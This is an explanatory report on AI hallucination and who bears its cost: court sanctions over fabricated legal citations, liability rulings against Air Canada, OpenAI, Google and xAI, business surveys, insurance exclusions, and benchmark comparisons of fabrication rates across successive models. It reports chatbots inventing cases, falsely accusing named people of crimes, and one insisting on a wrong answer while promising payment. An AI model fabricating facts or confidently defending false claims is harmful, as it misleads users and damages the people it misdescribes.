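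Magesh and colleagues found that GPT-4, without access to a legal database, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. But they had told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. If GPT-4 would otherwise have expressed doubt or declined to answer, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of retrieval.

The test is now more than two years old. In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, Charlotin calls it outdated and ridicules people who still use it to criticise current products. He says both legal tools and general models have become much better but gives no new error rate. The test by Liu and colleagues does not provide one either, because it covered only ChatGPT and did not count misread cases.

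Lawyers still get into trouble with such products. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters tool, and the Sixth Circuit warned that tools from trusted legal companies carry the same risk. Brinsa recounts in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm cited nonexistent authorities in eight filings. The lawyer responsible had wrongly believed that her AI tool was connected to Westlaw and checked its own citations.

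### How the cost could reach developers

American courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for its contents, whatever software produced it, so sanctions can change how developers train models only if someone passes the cost on to them. The sums are also tiny for a large technology company. Even if the 158 payments averaged $10,000, more than three times the median, they would total about $1.6 million.

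One fined lawyer told a court that they had relied on LexisNexis's explicit assurance about its citations, but still had to pay $3,500. Charlotin traced how such assurances have changed. In the title of a 2024 post, LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and the same page now uses the word "trustworthy". Casetext, which first developed CoCounsel, had said that the product did not make up facts. Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext, now talks of reducing hallucinations and tells users to verify everything. This is good evidence of pressure on sellers, but the change it shows is in their advertising. Telling lawyers to check every citation protects the seller but doesn't necessarily make the product more accurate. Whether a company is liable for its chatbot's false statements is a separate legal question.

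Law firms can also switch to another research provider. A company that sells legal research has much to lose if its customers appear in court decisions for invented citations, so it has reason to add citation checks or buy a more reliable model from another developer. This pressure works best when firms know which products fail, but court decisions are a poor guide because the tool is named in only a fifth of cases involving American lawyers.

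People without lawyers have much less influence, although they account for most of the cases. Many use free chatbots, so a developer loses no subscription income when one of them stops using its product. Liu and colleagues also found that progress had stalled in free models. In a summary of their work, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson ask developers to build citation checks into free models, and suggest that a model too weak for legal work should abstain or pass the question to a stronger one.

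The technology to check whether a citation exists is already available. When the researchers gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and web search, it caught every nonexistent citation in their test. It was less reliable on subtler errors, and its overall scores imply that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. It also took an average of 15 steps to check a short excerpt from a brief. A law firm would pay for that to avoid a $3,000 fine, but the developer of a free chatbot would have to cover the cost itself, even though the user is the one fined if the check is left out.

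## Liability rulings: when a company answers for its chatbot

A lawyer who files a brief citing an invented case is responsible for it because the lawyer signed the brief. Customers who lose money because a company's chatbot gave them a false answer usually sue for misrepresentation. People whom a chatbot falsely accuses may lose business, and they sue for defamation. Courts have decided few such cases, and they disagree about how far a warning protects the company.

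### A refund the airline did not offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page on the airline's site that said the policy did not cover claims made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduced rate within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

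Moffatt took the claim to an online tribunal that handles certain disputes worth up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. The customer has to prove five things:

- the company owed the customer a duty of care
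- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
- the customer reasonably relied on the statement
- relying on it caused a loss

The airline owed a duty of care because it was selling Moffatt a service, and its web page contradicted the chatbot. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity that was responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is part of a company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on the site.

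The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one against the other. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the standard terms of its tickets, but never supplied the relevant text. Finally, it asked to deduct a $200 coupon, which Moffatt had not accepted.

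Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what he calculated the bereavement fares would have cost. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the total was $812.02. (He seems to have made two $10 slips in the airline's favour. The fares and taxes he lists give damages of $670.88.)

This small-claims decision binds no court, and it may not involve a hallucination. The chat took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. The reply could have been a script that an employee wrote wrongly or forgot to update. Rivers's reasoning would apply to generative AI too, since he saw no difference between a chatbot and a static page. But the tariff defence failed only for lack of evidence, and the decision mentions no warning that the chatbot might be wrong. A company that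 could produce a clear warning or contract term might have a stronger defence.

### American defamation suits

In the United States, people who sue for defamation generally have to show that the defendant was at fault. A public figure has to prove *actual malice*, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. When the defendant is a company, this depends on what the people responsible for the publication knew.

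Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI over an answer that ChatGPT gave to a journalist, Frederick Riehl. Riehl had asked it to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and ChatGPT's summary included the false claim that Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl doubted the answer and found within 90 minutes that it was false.

Georgia judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes her reasons at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025). She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact without checking it. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him of inaccuracies.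 She also counted the warnings and OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors as evidence against actual malice. Walters had also conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would hallucinate. Cason replied that this reasoning would make a developer liable for every error, however much care it took. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he offered none. A better-prepared plaintiff could point to the training experiments in which a reward for abstaining greatly reduced wrong answers, and ask why the developer had not used such a reward. Even then, Goldman notes, OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

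Goldman adds that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, there is no point in bringing such cases. But Riehl was an unusually sceptical reader. Participants in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues usually relied on plainly worded answers.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says its customers believed a false statement about it on Google. According to PPC Land, former customers told the company they had cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, and the case was still pending late that year. If Wolf River can prove its account, it will have both readers who acted on the false statement and a financial loss, which Walters lacked.

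The activist Robby Starbuck has sued Meta and Google over what their chatbots said about him. Meta's chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he dropped that case. His suit against Google lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including that he had been accused of raping a minor, had abused an ex-wife who does not exist and had shot a man in the leg. He also alleges that the chatbots invented sources for their claims.

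In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Starbuck's suit. At this stage he had only to show that he could conceivably win. He alleges, among other things, that Google's AI reported giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck could not call its AI unreliable and then rely on its statements. The objection is fair because a chatbot's account of its past conversations could easily be another hallucination. Adams accepted the figure for now because it was possible.

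Google also relied on the Georgia ruling and on its own warnings to users. Adams replied that Cason had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, but she had no evidence yet of what Google's warnings said or who saw them. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. The biggest difference from Walters's case is that Starbuck says he complained repeatedly, including in two letters to Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is a much weaker defence if the company knew of a specific falsehood and did nothing.

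### German injunctions

In two German cases the claimants asked for an order to stop the false statements, not for damages. A German court can grant such an order without finding the company at fault, so the care that helped OpenAI in Georgia would be no defence.

xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly to users from its own account on X. In August 2025 it listed Campact, a German campaigning association, among institutions that depended heavily on state funding, and added that much of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, and xAI offered no evidence when it had the chance. The Hamburg regional court banned xAI from repeating the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025).

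The Hamburg judges expected readers to give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. They did not accept that readers would discount a post because an AI wrote it. The judges also held that xAI had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on the account.

In Munich, two related publishing companies sued over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google suggested adding the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam). The overview for that search began with "Ja" (yes) and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publishers to companies they had no connection to. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

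The regional court there, LG München I (2026), ruled in May 2026 that the overview was Google's own statement. German law gives search engines some protection because they cannot check every page they link to. The judges held that this protection did not cover text that Google's system had written in its own words, with claims found in none of the linked pages. PPC Land notes that the judges also reasoned that protecting Google would have left the victims without a remedy, since they could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusation.

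Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a publisher remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it. The overview made sense on its own and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link. This is a reasonable objection, because the main attraction of overviews is that they save people from reading the sources.

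The publishers complained on 2 February 2026, and an overview eight days later was much the same. Later versions added that the shop should not be confused with the dubious company. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the court found this kind of fix insufficient because the system could generate similar claims again. Connor reports for the broadcaster DW that Google planned to appeal and that the ruling is not final.

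Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case. A perfume company had objected to overviews that pointed shoppers to cheaper imitations. The judges found that users would see the overviews as search results, partly because each statement matched a linked page. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) contrasts the two decisions and describes the Berlin approach as closer to how AI search works in practice. But the ruling has little bearing on overviews that contain invented accusations, because the perfume company's complaint was not about a fabrication.

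### A wrong campus in Hangzhou

Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000*, describes a Chinese user who was researching universities for a sibling. The chatbot gave the wrong location for a main campus, insisted it was right and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan, according to CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*.

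The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, explains that the judges treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove the developer was at fault. They also held that an AI cannot act as a company's agent, so the chatbot's promise of money did not bind the developer.

The facts of this case were very different from those in the Air Canada decision, so the two rulings are less opposed than they look. Moffatt relied on a statement about the airline's own refund policy and lost money. In Hangzhou, the false information had not affected the user's later decisions, as Sixth Tone reports, so there was no loss to compensate.

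The Hangzhou and Munich judges disagreed about control. The Hangzhou judges thought developers have limited control over a chatbot's answers, while the Munich judges thought Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it. Both may be right about the product they considered, because a search overview has sources to check and a model that answers from memory may not.

### What the rulings reward

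The table shows the money at stake in the decided cases, along with how each court treated warnings.

| Case | Money | Warnings to users |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | C$812.02 paid to the customer | None mentioned |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Nothing | Helped OpenAI on two grounds |
| Hamburg, xAI | Case valued at €10,000; fines of up to €250,000 for each breach | None mentioned |
| Munich, Google | 80% of court costs; fines of up to €250,000 for each breach | Users' general knowledge that AI errs did not protect Google |
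| Hangzhou | Nothing | Part of the care expected of a developer |

These sums are trivial for a large company, but applying the same principle to every misled customer can cost far more. Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 100,000 refund questions a year and gets 1% wrong, and that each error costs a customer C$650. If 10 of the 1,000 misled customers claim, the airline pays C$6,500. If all of them claim, it pays C$650,000. Passing the hardest 10% of questions to staff at C$5 each would cost C$50,000, which is worthwhile only if many misled customers claim. Moffatt spent over a year pursuing a few hundred dollars through a tribunal, which most people will not do.

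The cheapest response for a company is to add a warning. Warnings helped in Georgia, and Liang advises developers in China to make theirs conspicuous and repeat them. However, a warning that appears under every answer doesn't help readers tell fabrication from fact. The Munich judges noted that the overview itself gave no hint that it was unreliable, which leaves open whether expressing specific doubt beside the accusation would have helped Google.

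The rulings also give companies a reason to act on complaints. Starbuck's case may depend on what Google did after he complained. Grünecker suggests that the duty to check after a complaint could matter more to search companies than whose statement an overview is. But a developer can block false claims about one person or company without making its model less likely to invent claims about others.

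Narrower bots would prevent more of these errors. An airline can have its chatbot quote the refund policy word for word or send refund questions to staff. A search company can restrict its overviews to claims that the linked pages support, or show no overview when someone searches for a name and the word "scam". In each of these cases, the company would have avoided the lawsuit if its chatbot had declined to answer. Grünecker worries that liability will make companies too restrictive, and an overview that avoided all accusations would also leave out true ones that customers need.

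Legal pressure to reduce false statements in general is much weaker. An invented dissertation title or a wrong date rarely costs anyone enough to sue over, so a developer could eliminate most of its legal risk and still have a model that guesses about everything else. None of these rulings shows that a developer changed how it trains its models, and Air Canada's case does not involve a separate developer. When a business rents a model and has to compensate a customer for the model's mistake, its contract with the developer largely determines whether it can recover the money.

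## Business customers: surveys, contracts and insurance

A business that loses money because of a fabricated answer can ask whoever supplied the work for a refund, claim on its insurance, or buy a more reliable model next time. Companies often say in surveys that inaccuracy worries them, but there is much less evidence that they spend money to avoid it.

### What companies tell surveys

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries in June and July 2025 for *The state of AI in 2025* (2025). Of the 1,753 whose organisations regularly used AI, 30% reported at least one negative consequence from inaccuracy in the past year. That was about twice the share for the next most common problem, AI output that nobody could explain. And 54% said their organisation was working to reduce the risk of inaccuracy.

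These figures measure fabrication only loosely, because "inaccuracy" would also cover a bad sales forecast. A company that once corrected a wrong number on a slide counts the same as one that lost a client. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits when executives see AI's risks as common but manageable.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* surveyed people responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Inaccuracy was their top concern, with 74% calling it a highly relevant risk, but only about 8% of organisations reported an AI incident of any kind. The gap between this and the earlier 30% is probably due to wording, since a company may reserve "incident" for problems serious enough to record. If so, most of the inaccuracy that businesses notice does them little harm. McKinsey also found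 that for nearly every risk, fewer organisations were acting on it than considered it relevant.

Companies can respond to the risk of hallucination without buying a better model. In the 2025 survey, the companies that profited most from AI were more likely than others to have rules for when a person must check its output. Such checks protect the company and its clients, but they give the developer no reason to change anything.

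### The Deloitte refund

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives. Deloitte's final report, dated July 2025, cited research that did not exist and included a made-up quotation attributed to a judge.

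DEWR learned of the problem from a journalist, whose enquiry of 22 August is among the emails and letters DEWR released. The enquiry listed two books attributed to the academic Lisa Burton Crawford. She had written neither book, but had published blog posts with similar titles.

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. At the end of the project, staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. According to Deloitte, the software produced false references even though staff had given it the complete list of sources. Reviewers corrected some of the errors but missed others. GPT-3.5 was already an old model by then, and its results in the tests by Liu and colleagues suggest it was a poor choice for citations.

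On 8 September, DEWR's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. She said that the payment had depended on a report that met "professional quality standards", and that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI. DEWR had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but Deloitte had not told it that AI had caused the citation errors. Deloitte repaid the instalment, which was about 22% of the original contract. In a letter of apology that October, Deloitte (2025) admitted that its staff had not followed appropriate review processes.

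An ordinary quality term was therefore enough to make fabrication expensive for a supplier. But Rishniw's letter also relied on the lack of disclosure, so it is unclear how much Deloitte would have repaid for the false citations alone. The term would not have helped if no one had looked up the cited books.

Deloitte appears to have borne the cost itself. The released letters contain no mention of a claim against OpenAI or Microsoft, whose cloud service hosted the models, and Deloitte blamed its own review. DEWR kept the report's recommendations. Its spokesman declined to say whether the department would hire Deloitte again, according to *Deloitte AI report* (2025). A month after the refund, Fortune (2025) covered allegations of fabricated research in a second Deloitte report, written for a government in Canada.

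### What insurers exclude

Most American businesses carry general liability insurance, which covers claims of bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The standard wording comes from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered insurers three optional clauses that exclude generative AI. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the broadest excludes all three kinds of claim when the harm arises out of generative AI. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury or damage from a company's products or finished work.

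Either of the first two clauses could remove a business's cover for a lawsuit if its chatbot falsely accused someone of fraud. But many losses from hallucination are purely financial, like Air Canada's refund or Deloitte's repayment, and general liability policies do not normally cover those. They fall under professional liability insurance, where the insurer W.R. Berkley has introduced a much wider exclusion, which it calls absolute. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that this exclusion removes cover for the use or development of AI, and even for failing to notice that a third party's content came from AI.

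It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. A year earlier there had been none, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. These records are regulatory filings, which allow an insurer to use an exclusion but do not show how many customers have one. A later article, Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026), reports that several of the largest insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed exclusions by April, but its headline goes further than the filings show. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO clauses at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

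An uninsured business bears the full cost of its chatbot's mistakes, which ought to make it more careful. But the exclusions apply to any claim connected with generative AI, so a business cannot regain cover by choosing a model that fabricates less. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, warns that a business may not know it has lost cover (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

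### Policies that cover chatbot errors

Other insurers have started to sell the missing cover. In 2025 the insurer Chaucer and the Canadian firm Armilla launched a policy that explicitly covers hallucinations, among other failures, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Armilla's policy for chatbot errors, sold through the Lloyd's market in London, pays legal costs and compensation only if the chatbot performs significantly worse than expected, according to The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*.

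Under that condition, the business still pays for ordinary errors. Suppose the insurer expects a chatbot to answer 95% of questions correctly. If an update cuts this to 80%, the insurance should cover the resulting claims. But if the chatbot stays at 95% and invents a refund policy for one customer, the business would probably have to pay that customer itself.

Older policies can provide very little cover for AI-related claims. A broker quoted in *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* said that a technology policy with a $5 million limit might pay no more than $25,000 for such claims.

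Insurance could reward reliability if premiums depended on how often a system fabricates. The start-up AIUC says it prices its cover this way. Its auditors try to make a company's AI agent hallucinate, leak data or do something dangerous, and Fortune (2025) reports that the price of cover reflects how safe the system is. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, says it was the first company to put such a policy into effect. But the incentive depends on the size of the discount, since saving 10% on a $20,000 premium would hardly influence a company that spends millions on AI.

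Testudo, another new seller, planned to cover customers' financial losses from AI misstatements but promised to avoid lengthy audits, according to Big I. Avoiding audits makes the policy easier to sell, but an insurer that does not test a chatbot will struggle to charge more for an unreliable one. Testudo also chose not to insure developers at first. Kenneally told Hinton that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies, so few can be receiving a discount for reliability.

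### A test that gives no credit for fabricated work

Buyers can also influence developers through the tests on which models compete. In May 2026, Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, released a benchmark of legal tasks. In each task, an AI agent receives an instruction and a client's documents and must produce a finished piece of work, much as a large firm would assign it (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*).

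Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks from Harvey. Three language models judge each piece of work against a list of criteria, and a separate check compares it with the client's documents. Work that meets every criterion still scores zero if it contains a *material* hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Harvey's own studies had found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which outputs legal professionals preferred. Nahar and colleagues, by contrast, found that the general public was more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Lawyers are better at spotting false statements about the law, and they are responsible for the briefs they sign.

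The table shows some of the leading models in early December 2026, each at its maximum effort setting.

| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per 100 tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 3 | $7.33 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 6 | $6.35 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 10.0% | 95.1% | 89 | $9.71 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 168 | $3.43 |
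| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 75 | $39.84 |

Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than any other model in the top 15 but came tenth, probably in large part because of the hallucination rule. The rule's effect is hard to measure exactly because a model also scores zero on a task if it misses a single criterion, and Artificial Analysis warns that these scores are not comparable with those from before the rule.

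The rule still rewards some guesses, even though it looks strict. Suppose a task requires the date on which a contract ends, and the model is unsure. If the model leaves the date out, it misses a criterion and scores zero. A wrong guess also scores zero, so the model loses nothing by guessing and might be right. For anything the task requires, the incentive is therefore the same as under accuracy-only scoring. The rule does discourage a model from adding invented details that nobody asked for.

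Artificial Analysis also publishes a "near-pass" rate, which allows one or two missed criteria but gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination. On that measure, leaving out one doubtful date can be better than guessing. The measure is also closer to what a supervising lawyer would want, because a gap is usually easier to find and fix than a convincing mistake.

### What else buyers pay for

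The risk of inaccuracy has not stopped businesses from spending more on AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey's latest survey, covered 1,719 people in May and June. Eight in ten said AI had made them more productive, and 60% expected their organisation to increase its investment in AI over the next year. One in five said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. For those buyers, a reliability check that triples the number of model calls would be hard to justify unless errors were expensive.

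A law firm that pays for a more expensive AI setting may get more finished work without getting fewer fabrications. On Harvey's tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort cost $2.49 per task and scored 8.1%, with 3 material hallucinations per 100 tasks. At maximum effort it cost $6.35 per task and scored 15.0%, with 6 per 100. The difference in hallucinations is only about four across the whole test, so it could be chance, but these results show no sign that the more expensive setting is more reliable.

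Whether a cautious model is worth buying depends mostly on how much an error costs. Suppose a finished memo saves a company $50 of staff time. One assistant completes every memo but puts a harmful fabrication in 2% of them. A more cautious assistant leaves a quarter of the memos to staff and puts a harmful fabrication in 0.5% of all memos.

| Cost of each fabrication | Gain per memo, first assistant | Gain per memo, cautious assistant |
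|---|---|---|
| $500 | $40 | $35 |
| $5,000 | −$50 | $12.50 |

A marketing department might reasonably choose the first assistant, and a law firm might choose the second. A developer that sells the same model to both has to decide which customer's errors matter more, or offer separate products, as OpenAI now does with Astra for Law.

None of this evidence shows a company changing its model supplier because of fabrications. Such switches would be easy to miss, since a business that uses models through an API can send its requests to a rival without telling anyone. Its old supplier would see the lost revenue but might never learn the reason.

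## Successive models tested: how far confident fabrication has fallen

A business can tell whether a newer model fabricates less than an older one only if both were given the same test. Since November 2025, Artificial Analysis has run its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, on successive models from all the leading developers. Several of those developers replaced their best model more than once during the year the results cover.

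### How the test works

Jackson and colleagues built the original version from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. A system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, dropped ambiguous ones and tested each on leading models to make sure the set was hard. An example question in the grading instructions asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case. The right answer is Faulkner County, and "Polk County" counts as a hallucination.

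The model has no web access, and its prompt instructs it to reply with just the answer or make clear that it doesn't know, because admitting this is better than giving a wrong answer. This is a rough version of the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues recommend, since it states a preference without numbers. Ordinary users rarely give such an instruction, so a model may guess more often in conversation than in this test.

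A second language model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, wrong or not attempted. If a model says it doesn't know but names two candidates, the reply counts as not attempted. The marking is otherwise strict. A reply that gives a software version as 1.5 when the full number is 1.5.0 counts as wrong, so some errors are incomplete answers rather than fabrications.

Subtracting the net score from the percentage correct gives wrong answers as a share of all questions. This share is easier to interpret than the hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of only the replies that were not correct. Claude 4.1 Opus, the best model in November 2025, got 36% right and had a net score of 4.8, so it was wrong on about 31%. Ordinary users would see far fewer errors, since most of their questions are much easier than these.

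### Changes to the grader and the questions

On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis switched to a different grading model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) described the effect as small, with most models' scores on its Intelligence Index moving by less than a point. However, the results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 suggest that the effect on the hallucination rate can be much larger.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a hallucination rate of 55% and a net score of 40 for the model at its launch in June, which together imply that it got about 61% right and 21% wrong. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the same model with a rate of 63.6% and 65.4% correct, which implies 22% wrong. The rate rose by nearly 9 points although the share of wrong answers barely changed. This is most likely because the new grader accepted some replies that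 the old one had marked as partially correct or not attempted, which left fewer replies in the rate's denominator.

This change was not visible in the index. At the time, accuracy made up 8% of the index and avoiding hallucination 4%. Fable 5's gain of about 4 points in accuracy raised its index score by a third of a point, and its higher hallucination rate lowered the score by a third of a point.

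Artificial Analysis also changed its grader earlier, in the first half of 2026, according to its methodology page. A difference of 5 or 10 points in the rate between models from different periods therefore means little, but a 40-point difference is too large to result from a new grader.

In October 2026, version 1.1 changed the questions as well. It has 3,000 questions, with the easiest removed, some new ones added and others corrected. Most models score lower on it than on version 1, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the two directly.

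### Results on the original questions

The table shows results on version 1, per 100 questions. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published rates and scores.

| Model | Grader | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Before August 2026 | 39 | 49 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Before August 2026 | 57 | 37 | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Before August 2026 | 56 | 39 | 88% |
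| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Before August 2026 | 55 | 22 | 49% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Before August 2026 | 39 | 39 | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (Anthropic) | Before August 2026 | 36 | 31 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Since August 2026 | about 58 | about 39 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Since August 2026 | about 62 | about 19 | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Since August 2026 | 65 | 22 | 64% |
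| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Since August 2026 | 67 | 24 | 73% |

Google's results are the easiest to interpret. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the same 88% hallucination rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had therefore added knowledge without making the model less likely to guess when it didn't know the answer. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had cut wrong answers by more than 40% while getting almost exactly as many questions right. Nearly all of that fall must have come from declining to answer, or only partly answering, questions that the older model got wrong.

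xAI's rate fell further. Grok 4 had a rate of 64% in November 2025. By April 2026, the leaderboard kept by Jackson and colleagues listed Grok 4.20 at 22% and a revised version of it at 17%, the lowest of any model at the time. But the rate alone does not show how many questions the new model could still answer.

OpenAI's rate rose before it fell. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 had a positive net score, meaning it gave more right answers than wrong ones. No model at the time got more than 39% of questions right, so GPT-5.1 must have got less than 39% wrong, which puts its rate below 64%. (The Decoder's figure of 81% for GPT-5.1 appears to belong to GPT-5.) The rate was later about 86% for GPT-5.5 and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

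When people criticised GPT-5.5's result, an OpenAI employee replied that the test allows no search, gives no credit for hedging and showed GPT-5.5 to be the most accurate model. All three points have some merit. ChatGPT can normally search. The prompt asks for only the answer, which leaves little room for "I think it's 1987, but check", and the grading instructions have no category for a wrong answer with a suitable warning. GPT-5.5 did have the highest accuracy, at 57%.

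GPT-5.5 gave 2 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models took the test under the same conditions, without search, so the lack of search doesn't explain the difference.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reversed the trend. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51%, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The table uses 62% as Astra's accuracy, about the highest its net score allows. If the true figure is lower, both models gave more wrong answers than the table shows, but Astra still gave about half as many as Sol.

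Anthropic started with a lower hallucination rate, but its progress has been less consistent. In November 2025 its small model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had a hallucination rate of only 26%, though it answered just 16% of the questions correctly. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 answer more questions correctly than their predecessors but also guess more readily. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained 7 points in net score over Opus 4.8 while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%. Fable 5.1 gave about 2 more right answers and about 2 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Fable 5, so its net score did not change.

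Anthropic's figures also come from more than one model, because the company sends requests flagged by its safety filters to an older model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8% of Fable 5's tasks across the whole index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

The hallucination rate can thus rise while users see fewer errors. GPT-5.5 had a higher rate than GPT-5 but gave about 12 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, because it answered more of them correctly. Wrong answers fell much more for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's. OpenAI's models went from 49 per 100 questions with GPT-5 to about 19 with GPT-6 Astra, a drop of about 60%. Anthropic's went from 31 with Claude 4.1 Opus to 24 with Fable 5.1, a drop of a little under a quarter, while their hallucination rate rose from 48% to 73%.

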